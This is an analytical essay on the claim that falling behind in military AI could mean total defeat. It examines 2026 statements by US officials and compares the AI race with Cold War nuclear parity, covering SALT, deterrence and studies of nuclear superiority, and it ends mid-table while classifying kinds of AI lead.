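# Military AI leads and nuclear parity: what losing an AI race would mean for national security

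## The claim that losing the AI race means losing a war

The AI race is the competition to build the most capable artificial intelligence and use it in the economy and in war. Writers on the subject mostly mean a contest between the United States and China, and they often compare it with the nuclear arms race of the Cold War. The United States and the Soviet Union each built tens of thousands of warheads, and Washington eventually accepted nuclear parity, a rough equality between the two arsenals by agreed measures such as launchers and warheads. In 2026, several American officials and commentators claimed that a country that falls behind in AI may never get the chance to catch up, and that its other defences may not help it. Their claim leaves little room for a settlement like nuclear parity.

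### Who made the claim, and when

In *The AI danger that matters most?*, a Washington Post column published on 17 September, Thiessen (2026) called the AI arms race as consequential as the nuclear one, "but the danger of falling behind is far more severe." He argued that the United States could always answer a Soviet lead in missiles by building missiles faster, whereas better AI helps to build the next AI, so a lead might grow until nobody could close it. Thiessen took that last point from a podcast interview with Chris Brose, president of the defence technology company Anduril.

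President Donald Trump made a shorter version of the claim on 13 September, when a reporter at the Irish Open golf tournament in Doonbeg asked him whether the AI industry should slow down or face regulation. Trump replied that the United States was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins", according to Associated Press' *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026). He repeated the line on the flight to Washington. The next day he posted it in capitals on Truth Social, as quoted in WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). He did not explain in any of these remarks what winning would consist of.

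Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had gone further a few days earlier. "There is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this," he said on 8 September at a Breitbart News event in Washington, adding that if China pulled away on AI, "nothing else would matter". Bloomberg's reporter took him to mean that the large American defence budget would fail to protect the country, in a story The Straits Times ran as *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race*. NDTV Profit's *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'* quotes him slightly differently and includes Iron Dome, Israel's missile defence system, among the things he said would no longer matter. He had made a milder version of the point in June, as Seth (2026) reported in *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*.

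All of this happened within ten days. On 12 September Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, had called on companies and governments to slow AI progress. Trump and Thiessen were responding to calls like that. Bessent spoke before Amodei's essay came out, but he too opposed a pause, and Bloomberg's reporter thought his remarks were aimed at Americans who object to data centres near their homes. House Speaker Mike Johnson said on CNN that hasty regulation would lose the race to China, and called that a threat to every American. On 23 September Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI official, rejected a slowdown as "unilateral disarmament", a phrase from the nuclear debate, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official*.

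A claim can be useful to the people making it and still be true. But because this one is useful, the public versions are mostly slogans, and anyone who wants to test them has to build the argument first. Svab, writing for The Epoch Times, asked ten defence and cybersecurity experts about the state of the race. Most thought the situation was not quite as apocalyptic as Bessent's line suggests, though they would not play it down either. One of them, the former Air Force intelligence officer McDaniel Wicker, compared bringing AI into national security now to "having the bomb after the war".

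### The opposing view

An April 2026 opinion essay in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, disputes the assumption behind all three statements, that a country either has AI or lacks it. The essay argues that AI improves continuously, with "no single threshold that confers decisive, let alone permanent advantage". An atomic bomb either works or does not, and only one country had it in 1945, whereas AI competitors keep entering the field and copying one another's advances. The essay adds that armed forces need models that have been tested, certified and built into working systems, and these need not be the newest. On this view, the advantage may go to the country that fields AI fastest across its forces, even if another country trained the best model.

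Others have made parts of the same case. In *America is Running the Wrong AI Race*, McDonald and Burrows describe a refrain among Western leaders that democracies must out-innovate China or face "existential strategic defeat". They argue that the ability to deploy AI at scale matters far more. According to Gulf News' *Who controls AI rules?*, Jensen Huang calls the contest an "infinite game", one without a finish line. Huang runs Nvidia, which sells chips to the contestants, so he also has a stake in the answer.

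Both camps draw on the 1940s and the Cold War, but they cite different precedents. Common Dreams (2026) cites a November 2025 executive order in which the Trump administration compared its AI programme to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. The Cipher Brief article rejects that precedent and prefers the arms control agreements that stabilised relations with Moscow. The historian Ferguson (2026), in *AI Is the Most Dangerous Arms Race in History*, is alarmed about the race and also wants arms control, along with a strategic doctrine like those eventually developed for nuclear weapons. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy.

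### Deterrence, first strike and second strike

Discussing the claim that losing the AI race means losing a war requires some nuclear terms, whether or not the analogy holds, because both countries have nuclear weapons.

*Deterrence* means preventing an attack by making the attacker expect to lose more than it could gain. It requires the means to inflict the harm and a threat that the other side believes. A *first strike* is a nuclear attack that a state launches before its enemy has used nuclear weapons. It usually aims to destroy the enemy's missiles, bombers and submarines before the enemy can use them to retaliate. An attack on those targets rather than on cities is a *counterforce strike*. A *second strike* is nuclear retaliation by the state that was struck first.

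A state has a *second-strike capability* if it can absorb a nuclear attack and still answer with a devastating nuclear strike. A first strike that destroys nine warheads in ten therefore fails if the remaining tenth can still wreck the attacker's cities. When both sides have this capability, they are mutually vulnerable, meaning each can devastate the other even after being hit first. Parity means having similar numbers of nuclear weapons, and it can exist without mutual vulnerability, just as mutual vulnerability can exist without parity.

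The harder part of deterrence is making an enemy believe the threat. Ferguson recalls that Henry Kissinger, later secretary of state, argued in *Nuclear Weapons and Foreign Policy* (1957) that threatening to use strategic nuclear weapons lacks credibility because it creates so high a risk of Armageddon. A state would plausibly launch to avoid its own destruction. It is much less clear that it would launch over a distant island or a shipping lane, so an enemy may decide to test the threat there.

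### Frontier models, and why the race has two runners

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general AI models at a given time. General models can do many kinds of task, unlike software made for one job, such as recognising tanks in drone footage. A model can stop being a frontier model within months, without getting any worse, as better ones are released. Claude, Gemini and Grok, made by the American companies Anthropic, Google and SpaceXAI, are families of frontier models. When politicians talk of leading in AI, they usually mean having the best frontier models, not having the most AI in working weapons and headquarters.

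Most makers of these models are in the United States and China. Ferguson sees two races at once, one among about five American companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI) and one between the United States and China, which has competing companies of its own. The American government has a similar view of the second race. The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* reports that, in the annual threat assessment of March 2026, US intelligence agencies called Beijing "the most capable competitor in this field" and judged that it aims to displace the United States as global AI leader by 2030. Most published estimates put Chinese models some months behind the best American ones.

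American politicians have also presented AI as a race the country must win. Foreign Affairs' *The Real AI Race* recounts that one of Trump's first acts on returning to office was an order to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance", and that his adviser David Sacks later cited the need to win the race as a reason to export advanced chips to the Gulf. Companies had been promoting the idea for years. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* opens with a full-page advertisement that Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, took out in The Washington Post the day after he attended Trump's inauguration. It told the new president that "America Must Win the AI War".

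Analysts disagree about how far China is running the same race. According to a Brookings analysis, Chinese policymakers want AI as a general-purpose technology for manufacturing, health care, research and government, and are not aiming at artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work. China's military and security agencies, however, have also long wanted AI. In a discussion that Brookings (2026) published in June, Kyle Chan said that the idea of a race "flattens everything". David Edelman agreed that it oversimplifies, but he saw a political and economic imperative in China that revolves around a race. In the United States, he thought the word was used more to justify policy after the fact.

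### The argument in three premises

Put together from these statements, and with one gap filled, the strong claim runs as follows.

1. A state that falls far enough behind in AI cannot catch up.
2. The side with much better AI would win a war against the other.
3. The loser's nuclear weapons would not protect it.

A nuclear-armed state that loses the AI race can therefore lose a war at a time that suits the winner, and can do nothing afterwards to change its position.

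Thiessen takes the first premise from Brose. It usually rests on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the research that produces their successors. The second premise is close to what Bessent said. The third is the gap in the argument. Bessent did not mention nuclear weapons in the remarks quoted above, but if "nothing else would matter" is literally true, then the American nuclear arsenal would not matter either. A lead that satisfied the second and third premises would be a decisive advantage, large enough for its holder to impose its will on every rival, including nuclear-armed ones.

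The premises do separate jobs, and dropping them one at a time shows what each contributes.

Suppose first that a trailing state can always catch up. Being behind is then dangerous only while the gap lasts, and a rival would have to start a war in that time to exploit it. Such a war could still be disastrous, but "losing the race" would mean a few dangerous years rather than a permanent defeat. Thiessen thinks the United States could always remedy this kind of danger in the missile race by speeding up production.

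A lead could also be permanent but of little use in battle, perhaps because weapons stocks, geography and training matter more, or because both sides' AI is good enough for military use. The loser might then be permanently poorer and less influential, but its armed forces could still hold their own against the winner's.

The case where only the third premise fails is harder because of Kissinger's problem. The trailing state's army might collapse in the field while its missile submarines stayed hidden at sea. Its enemy would then have to avoid anything that might provoke a nuclear launch, which rules out conquest and probably much else. The trailing state could still lose a smaller war. The United States lost in Vietnam and the Soviet Union lost in Afghanistan with their nuclear arsenals intact, and neither had fallen behind its opponent in technology.

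So the third premise could come true in two ways. AI might help the leader to destroy or block the loser's weapons, so that no devastating reply arrives. Or the weapons might survive while the stakes stay too low for anyone to believe in their use. Only the first way threatens a nuclear-armed state with total defeat, and it is the sense that the strong conclusion needs. Several weaker conclusions get by on less:

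| Conclusion about the trailing state | Premises it needs |
|---|---|
| It stays behind for good | 1 |
| Without nuclear weapons, it can lose a war while the gap lasts | 2 |
| With nuclear weapons, it can lose a limited war while the gap lasts | 2 |
| With nuclear weapons, it can suffer total defeat while the gap lasts | 2 and 3 |
| With nuclear weapons, it is open to total defeat from then on | 1, 2 and 3 |

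People who argue about "losing the AI race" are often talking about different rows of the table. Someone worried about a war over Taiwan can make their case with the third row alone, while accepting that nobody is going to conquer the United States. Bessent's "no day after tomorrow" belongs in the bottom row.

The bottom row is also the least likely to be true, because it requires all three premises to hold. Someone might give the first premise a 70 per cent chance, the second 70 per cent if the first holds, and the third 70 per cent if both hold. They would find each step fairly convincing, but should put the chance of all three at about 34 per cent. These figures are only illustrative. A one-in-three chance of permanent defencelessness would still be reason enough for a government to act.

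The strong claim supports "do not slow down", the conclusion Trump and Thiessen draw, only if slowing down would forfeit the lead. Anthropic, whose chief executive, Amodei, wants a slower pace, has also published a case for keeping America ahead of China that relies on export controls to limit China's supply of advanced chips. If such controls could preserve the lead at a slower pace, a person could accept all three premises and still agree with Amodei.

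The argument is the same whichever country is behind. Speaking about the United States, Victor Gao, vice-president of the Centre for China and Globalisation, a Chinese think tank, told an audience in Malaysia that China "will never allow any country in this world to achieve AI dominance", according to NDTV Profit, citing the South China Morning Post.

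## What nuclear parity was, and whether being ahead mattered

The United States was ahead of the Soviet Union in nuclear weapons for about twenty-five years, at first because it was the only country that had any. It then signed agreements that treated the two arsenals as roughly equal, and Americans have argued ever since about whether this harmed their country. This history is relevant to AI because it is the best-documented case of a great power giving up a lead in a technology that might decide wars.

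### From monopoly to parity

The Manhattan Project tested its first device in New Mexico in July 1945, and American aircraft dropped two atomic bombs on Japan the following month. Nobody else had the bomb until August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested one. By then the United States had about 200, according to a Carnegie Endowment analysis by Vaynman and Williams (2005). By 1953 both countries had developed thermonuclear bombs, which were roughly a thousand times more powerful.

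The Soviet test ended the monopoly but not the lead, because the United States built warheads much faster throughout the 1950s. The estimates in CNDP India's *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009* run as follows:

| Year | American warheads | Soviet warheads | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1949 | 235 | 1 | 235 to 1 |
| 1955 | 3,057 | 200 | 15 to 1 |
| 1962 | 27,387 | 3,322 | 8 to 1 |
| 1965 | 31,982 | 6,129 | 5 to 1 |

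The lead grew from 234 warheads to almost 26,000, but as a ratio it shrank from 235:1 to about 5:1.

Halfway through this build-up, many Americans believed they were losing. The Soviet Union had put the first satellite into orbit in 1957 on a rocket that could carry a warhead across the world. In the 1960 presidential campaign, John F. Kennedy accused the Eisenhower administration of allowing a "missile gap" to open. Satellite photographs later showed that the Soviet Union had only a handful of intercontinental missiles, fewer than the United States. Tilden (2026), in *Contriving Imaginary Gaps in Nuclear Deterrence*, calls the gap "a bald fiction". Tilden, a former senior official at the Department of Energy, thinks American officials still talk up such gaps to get new weapons funded. He cites the political scientist Robert Jervis, who noticed during the Cold War that American advocates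 of a weapon tended to exaggerate their country's weakness. If they then failed to get the weapon, their own arguments had made the country look weak.

The real Soviet build-up came after the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when Moscow withdrew its missiles from Cuba under American pressure. *SALT II*, a chapter of the U.S. Department of Defense's official history, attributes the outcome to American superiority in both nuclear weapons and local conventional forces. The Soviet Union then concentrated on land-based intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs).

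American forecasters now made the opposite mistake. Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, estimated that the Soviet Union had 310 to 364 ICBM launchers in 1966, against 934 American ones. In his *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*, he expected the Soviet number to reach between 660 and 1,000 by 1971. The ceiling that the two countries agreed on in 1972 allowed the Soviet Union 1,618. Even allowing for silos that were still under construction, his forecast was far too low. Within a decade the Americans had overestimated and then underestimated their rival's missile force, even though missile silos are large objects.

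Thiessen is right that the United States could have answered Soviet missiles with more missiles. For the most part it chose not to, because more missiles would not have made Americans much safer. McNamara considered a programme that would keep American deaths very low whatever the Soviet Union did, but rejected it as very expensive and probably impossible. He kept the main ICBM force at 1,000 Minuteman missiles. The total American stockpile peaked at 31,255 warheads in 1967, according to a Pentagon fact sheet quoted in Tsui's *Number of Nuclear Warheads*. That is slightly below the unofficial estimate for 1965 in the table.

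The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) opened in Helsinki in autumn 1969. In May 1972 President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed two agreements. The Interim Agreement froze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited each country to two defensive sites with 100 interceptors apiece, far too few to stop a large attack, so both populations stayed exposed to retaliation. Some critics in Washington thought it immoral to leave people exposed in this way. Others objected that the Interim Agreement let the Soviet Union have more missiles than the United States.

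The world's nuclear arsenal kept growing under parity. Kristensen and Norris (2013) estimate in *Global nuclear weapons inventories, 1945–2013* that the world total passed 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s. The United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, built about 97 per cent of all warheads ever made.

### What the negotiators counted

An agreement on equality needs a unit. Negotiators had three main ones, and the two sides were ahead on different ones.

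A *launcher* is a missile silo, a missile tube on a submarine or, in some counts, a bomber. The 1972 ceiling for ICBMs was 1,054 for the United States and 1,618 for the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union could also have up to 950 missiles on submarines, while the United States had 656.

The United States was ahead in *warheads*. It had learned to fit several to one missile and aim each at a different target, using multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs). The Interim Agreement limited neither warheads nor MIRVs. American officials accepted fewer launchers partly because each American missile could hit more targets and was more accurate.

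*Throw-weight* is the useful load a missile can carry to its target. Soviet missiles were much bigger, so the Soviet Union led on this measure. A large throw-weight leaves room for heavier warheads, or for more of them once engineers have mastered MIRV.

James Schlesinger, who became secretary of defense in 1973, thought throw-weight was the measure that mattered. At a breakfast in August 1974, Henry Kissinger, who ran the negotiations for the White House, asked him whether the Soviet Union could have more launchers in exchange for an American lead in missiles with multiple warheads. Schlesinger refused, saying that the many warheads on American submarine missiles were too small and too inaccurate to destroy a Soviet silo. He wanted "essential equivalence", by which he chiefly meant roughly equal throw-weight. Ted Greenwood and Michael Nacht described the aim more loosely in a *Foreign Affairs*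 article, which Muskie had printed in the Congressional Record (*Counterforce Strategy*, 1974). They wrote that the two forces could differ as long as the differences did not all favour the Soviet Union.

Schlesinger feared that a couple of hundred large Soviet missiles, each with several accurate warheads, might destroy nearly all the Minuteman missiles in their silos. American submarines would survive, but their warheads could not hit the remaining Soviet missiles. The president could then either do nothing or destroy Soviet cities, knowing that the Soviets would destroy American cities in return. A Soviet leader might risk the attack, expecting the president to do nothing.

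Many people in the government thought this far-fetched. The National Security Council staff argued in 1972 that even if Minuteman became vulnerable in theory, the submarines would still deter an attack. The Joint Chiefs of Staff judged that a successful strike on Minuteman with the Soviet missiles of the time would be "extremely difficult, if not impossible", and the Air Force considered the danger grossly exaggerated. Greenwood and Nacht also reported that dust and blast from the first explosions could damage or deflect the warheads arriving after them.

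Numbers also mattered politically. Paul Nitze, a member of the American SALT delegation, wanted both the reality and the appearance of equality. His *The Strategic Balance Between Hope and Skepticism*, written around 1974, describes a discussion of this with Elliot Richardson, Schlesinger's predecessor. Nitze cared most about removing any temptation to strike first. Richardson gave equality a higher priority because he had been persuaded that Americans would not long tolerate being behind, and that the risk of war would be greatest if the Soviet Union got clearly ahead and the United States began racing to catch up. On this view, parity was worth having even if the numbers were militarily meaningless.

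### Why mutual vulnerability did the work

Defense Department historians define strategic parity by each side's ability to retaliate, not by numbers of weapons, so they are really describing mutual vulnerability. Equal numbers were neither necessary nor sufficient for keeping the peace, but using "parity" for both equal numbers and mutual vulnerability makes it sound as though equal numbers kept it.

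McNamara planned around retaliation. In his September 1967 San Francisco speech, *Mutual Deterrence*, he called for an "assured-destruction capability", meaning a second-strike capability reliable enough to do unacceptable damage to any aggressor or group of aggressors.

His department defined "unacceptable" as killing 20 to 25 per cent of the Soviet population and destroying half of Soviet industry, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Editorial Note* on the subject. Officials chose these figures by judgment, not from evidence of what Soviet leaders feared. They also calculated how much damage different amounts of retaliation would do. One hundred warheads, each equivalent to a million tons of TNT, would kill about 37 million people, or 15 per cent of the population, and destroy 59 per cent of industry. A second hundred would add only 6 percentage points to the deaths and 13 to the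 industrial destruction. Beyond that, each extra warhead would add less and less destruction for its cost, because the largest targets would already have been destroyed.

A hypothetical example shows when a lead in warheads matters. Suppose a country owns 1,000 warheads and 15 per cent of them survive a first strike, leaving 150. If 100 warheads landing on the attacker would be unacceptable to it, and all the survivors get through, the attacker is deterred. Whether the attacker owns 1,000 warheads or 2,000 makes no difference, as long as 150 of the defender's warheads still survive and get through. Now suppose the country owns only 100 warheads. The same survival rate leaves it with 15, and the attacker might decide it could bear that. The size of the defender's arsenal matters here, because it needs about 670 warheads to have 100 left.

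The example holds the surviving share fixed, and a real attacker would try to reduce it. If only 5 per cent of the 1,000 warheads survived, the defender would have 50 left and would be below the line. Extra warheads help the attacker to reduce the share when the targets are silos and airfields whose positions it knows. They are much less use against a submarine that it cannot find. A second-strike capability therefore depends on three quantities: how many weapons a country has, what share survives, and what share of the survivors gets past the enemy's defences. Counting the first alone can be very misleading. Nitze objected to talk of "overkill" for this reason, since it counted weapons in storage and ignored whether they would survive and reach their targets. (Premise 3 of the strong claim about AI needs one of the last two quantities to collapse.)

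McNamara's own figures show that the United States was ahead but still vulnerable. In the memorandum to President Lyndon Johnson, he expected the United States to lead in ICBMs, submarine missiles and heavy bombers in 1971. According to his casualty table, even if the United States attacked first that year, the surviving Soviet weapons would kill 28 per cent of Americans, well over 50 million people. No president would have regarded that as winning, and it is hard to see how a larger lead would have helped.

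McNamara also allowed for large losses of American weapons. In the 1967 speech he said that U.S. forces on alert carried more than 2,200 weapons, and that 400 of them, delivered on the Soviet Union, would destroy over a third of its population and half of its industry. The Soviet Union would have had to stop more than four-fifths of the weapons on alert to keep the damage below that level.

The late 1950s were a more dangerous time, although the United States was much further ahead. Nitze recalled that both countries then kept most of their nuclear forces on a few exposed airfields, and neither had good early warning. Whichever attacked first might have gained an overwhelming advantage. Equal bomber fleets would not have helped, because each side would still have had good reason to attack before it lost its aircraft, much as the European powers in 1914 felt they had to mobilise before their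 enemies did. Silos, submarines and better warning systems reduced the incentive to strike first.

One weakness in this reasoning is that the level of unacceptable damage depends on the judgement of the leader considering an attack, which nobody else can measure. In 1983, a presidential commission on nuclear forces, chaired by the retired general Brent Scowcroft, described deterrence as "the set of beliefs in the minds of the Soviet leaders" and warned against assuming that they feared what Americans would fear. Its report has been partly reprinted by the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank that favours strong nuclear forces. The commission wanted weapons able to destroy military bunkers and silos, which it thought Soviet leaders valued most. If that is right, killing a quarter of the population might not be the relevant threat, and more accurate weapons might strengthen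 deterrence. But the commission's argument is about which targets to threaten, and carrying out that threat would still require forces that survive an attack.

### Did superiority win disputes?

Kissinger gave the best-known statement of the case against superiority at a news conference in Moscow in July 1974. He asked, "What in the name of God is strategic superiority?" and questioned what anyone could do with it when both arsenals were so large. By 1979 he regretted the remark. He told the Senate, which was considering the second SALT treaty, that it had reflected "fatigue and exasperation, not analysis". He said that if the United States alone dropped out of the race, a younger group of Soviet leaders would probably find a use for superiority.

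His other argument that year was stronger. NATO's strategy had always depended on American nuclear superiority to offset the Soviet Union's larger armies near its own borders. He told an audience in Brussels that even equality was therefore a large change. A threat to start a nuclear war over Berlin is easier to believe from a country that expects to come through the war in fairly good shape. Once both countries could destroy each other, Washington needed another way to protect its allies, mainly with conventional forces. Parity may have made American promises to other countries less believable, even though it did not make the United States easier to conquer. This part of the nuclear debate is the closest to current worries about AI and Taiwan.

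Jervis took the other side in a 1979 article, *Why Nuclear Superiority Doesn't Matter*. He agreed that nuclear weapons affect bargaining, but thought that extra ones add nothing when each side has a second-strike capability, because neither government can make the war much worse for its enemy or much better for itself. The outcome of a dispute then depends on resolve, meaning how much each side cares about what is at stake and how much risk it will run. Charles Glaser, another scholar of nuclear strategy, sets out this reasoning in *Roundtable, Volume X, No. 25* (Goldgeier, Glaser and colleagues, 2019). He adds that once many tens of warheads had hit a country's ports, power stations and cities, its whole economy and society might collapse, and further warheads would do little more damage.

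The political scientist Matthew Kroenig thinks Jervis is wrong about resolve. He argues that a leader who expects to lose less in a nuclear war will run more risk of one, so superiority itself produces resolve. He compares a crisis to a game of chicken in which the driver of the smaller car is likely to swerve first. In the roundtable, T. Negeen Pegahi of the Naval War College asks why the driver of the larger car would be any more willing to die. Kroenig replies to his critics that if the United States needed only a modest number of submarines, it is odd that presidents of both parties kept paying for so much more.

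That answer shows that American leaders believed in superiority, or at least found it hard to vote against, but not that superiority worked. To find out whether it did, scholars have turned to the record of past crises.

#### Fifty-two pairs and two hundred threats

Kroenig (2013), in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, assembled 52 observations, each of one nuclear-armed state facing another in a crisis. For each, he recorded which state had more warheads and whether the first state won. States with more warheads won more often, and the result held after he allowed for differences in conventional strength.

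Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann published a rival study in the same journal issue. They examined about 200 "compellent threats" made between 1918 and 2001. A compellent threat is a demand, backed by force, that another state change its behavior, for example by withdrawing its troops or giving up territory. Nuclear-armed states succeeded with such threats no more often than states without nuclear weapons. Sechser and Fuhrmann argue that nuclear weapons are useless for conquest and that using them would badly damage a state's own interests, so a threat to use them for gain is hard to believe.

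These results don't necessarily conflict, because the studies ask different questions. Kroenig compares nuclear states with each other to see whether having more warheads helps. Sechser and Fuhrmann mainly compare states that have nuclear weapons with states that don't, and most of the states in their study had none. They also count only attempts to change the status quo. Kroenig uses an existing database of international crises, which counts a state as winning if it got what it wanted, including when it wanted to prevent a change. CNAS's *How worried should U.S. policymakers be about nuclear blackmail?* (2014) suggests that both could be right. Nuclear threats might usually not be credible enough to work, while a crisis between two nuclear states might carry enough risk of escalation for the nuclear balance to matter.

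Kroenig's result is fragile, however. Higgins, Huff and Strezhnev (2013) re-examined his data in *Survivability not Superiority*, a draft paper from Harvard. His 52 observations are 26 pairs, each counted once from each side. If the United States beats the Soviet Union in a crisis, the Soviet Union cannot have beaten the United States, so the second observation adds little. Kroenig tried to correct for this, but a coding error spoiled the correction. In his original analysis, an association as strong as the one he found would have turned up by chance about 0.3 per cent of the time if superiority had no effect. With the error fixed and a method suited to small samples, the figure was about 7 per cent, above the 5 per cent limit Kroenig had used.

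Kroenig's codings are also open to argument. He scores a victory as 1 and a compromise, stalemate or defeat as 0. Following Kissinger's memoirs, he scored the 1969 border fighting between China and the Soviet Union as a Soviet victory, but the crisis database listed it as a stalemate, and Chinese troops stayed on the disputed island afterwards. He included Israel as a nuclear power in the Six-Day War of 1967, though American intelligence did not think it had a usable weapon yet. He treated India as superior to Pakistan in 1999 and 2001, although estimates of the two arsenals overlapped. Higgins and colleagues found that giving their full set of corrections about a 5 per cent chance of being right was enough to make the link between superiority and victory statistically insignificant, even by a looser 10 per cent standard.

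A second-strike capability did correlate with winning in almost every version of their analysis. This fits the invented example, where deterrence comes from the weapons that survive a first strike. But Higgins and colleagues warn against relying too heavily on this finding, given so few cases. They also point out that the state with more nuclear weapons nearly always had stronger conventional forces too. In the Cuban crisis, for example, the United States had about eight times as many warheads, but it also controlled the seas around Cuba, and no statistical method can show how the crisis would have gone with only one of those advantages.

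#### Very large leads

A lead of a few per cent in warheads is very small, so Lauren Sukin and Abby Fanlo examined what happens as the gap grows. Sukin describes the results in the Carnegie Endowment's *When Nuclear Superiority Isn't Superior* (2023). They used the same crisis database, extended to 2010, and tried every cut-off for calling one side superior. When one extra warhead counted as superiority, superiority was associated with winning, as Kroenig had found. When they counted only crises in which one state had at least twice as many warheads as the other, the advantage disappeared. At eighteen to one, the weaker state deterred the stronger one 82 per cent of the time. At fifty to one or more, the stronger state failed to get what it wanted in every crisis, with one arguable exception.

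Sukin argues that very weak states show more resolve because they are often fighting for their survival. That is plausible, but the same pattern could arise because a much weaker state will usually avoid a confrontation unless the issue is vital to it or it has some other advantage, such as being close to the battlefield. Disputes that the stronger state would have won easily then never become crises, so they are missing from the data. The fifty-to-one cases are evidence against the idea that a state with an enormous lead can simply make others obey, but they don't show that a government should want fewer weapons.

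Glaser's deeper objection is that no American–Soviet crisis tests whether having more nuclear weapons matters when each side can destroy the other. Several of the episodes in Kroenig's list, such as the Angolan war of 1975, were never close to a nuclear war, and the serious ones over Berlin and Cuba took place before mutual vulnerability was clearly established. This slightly overstates the case, because Kroenig's case studies include the superpower confrontation during the 1973 Arab–Israeli war, when both sides had forces that could survive an attack. But one or two cases would not settle much either way. The theory that superiority is useless under mutual vulnerability rests mostly on reasoning about what a nuclear war would do, with little evidence from crises for or against it.

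### What the monopoly years show

There was no mutual vulnerability from 1945 to 1949, because the United States could drop an atomic bomb on the Soviet Union and the Soviet Union could not reply in kind. If an exclusive lead in a powerful weapon were enough to settle disputes, we should see evidence of it in these years.

Washington did not get its way on most things while it alone had the bomb. The Soviet Union installed Communist governments across eastern Europe and rejected the American plan for international control of atomic energy. Czech Communists took power in February 1948, and in June Stalin blockaded West Berlin. The monopoly also did not stop the Soviet Union from building its own bomb, and by the time of the first Soviet test, Mao Zedong's forces had nearly won the Chinese civil war. Washington did have some successes. Soviet troops left northern Iran in 1946, and Stalin lifted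 the Berlin blockade after eleven months. The bomb may have helped in both cases, but American diplomacy and the airlift explain them at least as well. The bomb may also have discouraged a Soviet attack on western Europe, if Stalin ever considered one.

The next year was little different. In 1950 the United States had 369 warheads and the Soviet Union had 5, a ratio of about 74 to 1. American-led forces crossed into North Korea that autumn, seeking its surrender, but Chinese troops had driven them back by December, even though China had no nuclear weapons.

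Anyone who expects an AI lead to be decisive can fairly object that the early nuclear monopoly was weaker than it sounds. According to CNDP India, the United States had 11 bombs in 1946 and 32 in 1947. Only aircraft could deliver them, and the Soviet army was already in the middle of Europe. Washington could have hurt the Soviet Union badly, but it could not have disarmed or occupied it. It also never tried very hard to exploit its advantage, and it rejected proposals from some Americans for a preventive war.

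The reluctance to use the bomb matters as much as the shortage of bombs. A weapon that can only kill a large part of a city is poorly suited to winning a dispute over who governs Czechoslovakia. If that is why the nuclear monopoly achieved so little, the lesson applies to AI only to the extent that AI is similarly hard to use. AI that helped a state spy, disable networks or win a small battle would not have this drawback.

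### What made parity workable

The United States and the Soviet Union could live with rough equality because of four features of the weapons and of the time, even though they did not trust each other and their arsenals were never identical.

**Each side could count the other's weapons.** Both governments had satellites that photographed the other's silos and shipyards. Nitze's delegation would accept only limits it could check this way, so the 1972 agreement limited launchers. Accuracy mattered at least as much to an attacker, but the agreement could not limit it because neither side could verify it. To get around this problem, Nitze imagined a treaty in which both sides replaced their ICBMs with thousands of tiny ones, each with a throw-weight of no more than 200 pounds. One such missile could not destroy more than one silo, however accurate it was. He did not expect the Soviet Union to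 accept the treaty.

**Beyond a certain level, more weapons added little.** If the second hundred warheads do far less damage than the first hundred, a government can let its rival have somewhat more without feeling defenceless, and it can survive a miscount. American forecasts of the Soviet missile force were off by hundreds in 1966, but the United States could still retaliate. An error of that size would have been catastrophic if each side had had only 50 warheads. The Scowcroft commission therefore warned against cutting launchers so deeply that the rest became easier to destroy.

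**Enough of the forces could survive an attack.** Missile submarines could stay hidden for months, and the different forces protected one another. The commission explained that if a Soviet planner timed all his warheads to explode together at the bomber bases and missile silos, many of the bombers would have time to take off. If he hit the bomber bases first, with missiles fired from nearby submarines, the Americans could launch their ICBMs before the warheads aimed at the silos arrived. The 1972 limits on missile defence also helped, because surviving missiles are a deterrent only if the attacker can't shoot them down.

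**Change was slow enough for treaties.** New missiles took years to test and build, and much of that work was visible from above. McNamara thought he might get about three years' notice before the Soviets had enough missiles with multiple warheads to matter. The first SALT agreements took two and a half years to negotiate, so diplomats could just about keep up. The second treaty took from November 1972 until June 1979, and the Senate never ratified it. Meanwhile, both countries put multiple warheads on more of their missiles, as the 1972 agreement allowed. The Defense Department historians conclude that this made the arms race worse. Multiple warheads also gave an advantage to whoever fired first, because one missile could destroy several others still in their silos.

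## What a lead in military AI is, and whether it can be counted

The SALT negotiators argued over whether to count launchers, warheads or throw-weight, but they agreed that they were counting nuclear forces. A lead in AI can mean better frontier models, more computing power, wider use of AI across the armed forces, or better AI in weapons. A country can be ahead on one of these and behind on another. Most published estimates of the gap between the United States and China cover only the models.

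### Four kinds of lead

A lead in *frontier models* means having better general models than the rival. Researchers measure it by giving both countries' models the same tests. They can report the gap in capability (the difference in scores) or in time (how many months after the leader the follower reaches the same score).

A lead in *computing power* means having more and faster chips, with the data centres and electricity to run them. Developers need chips to train a model and again whenever anyone uses it. A country with ten times as many chips could run roughly ten times as many copies of the same model, so this lead could matter even if both countries had identical software.

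A lead in *military use* means that AI does more of the work across the armed forces, such as sorting intelligence, planning operations and ordering spare parts. This is diffusion, the spread of a technology through an organisation or economy, as distinct from its invention. Outsiders can't easily observe it because most of the evidence is on classified networks and in the daily habits of staff officers.

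A lead in *fielded weapons* means having better AI inside drones, missiles and sensors. These systems often run small, specialised models on their own chips, and those models need not come from the companies that make frontier models. A satellite photo can show a row of drones, but not whether they can still find a target after the enemy jams their radio link. A software update could change that ability overnight.

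| Lead in | What an outsider can measure | What the measurement misses |
|---|---|---|
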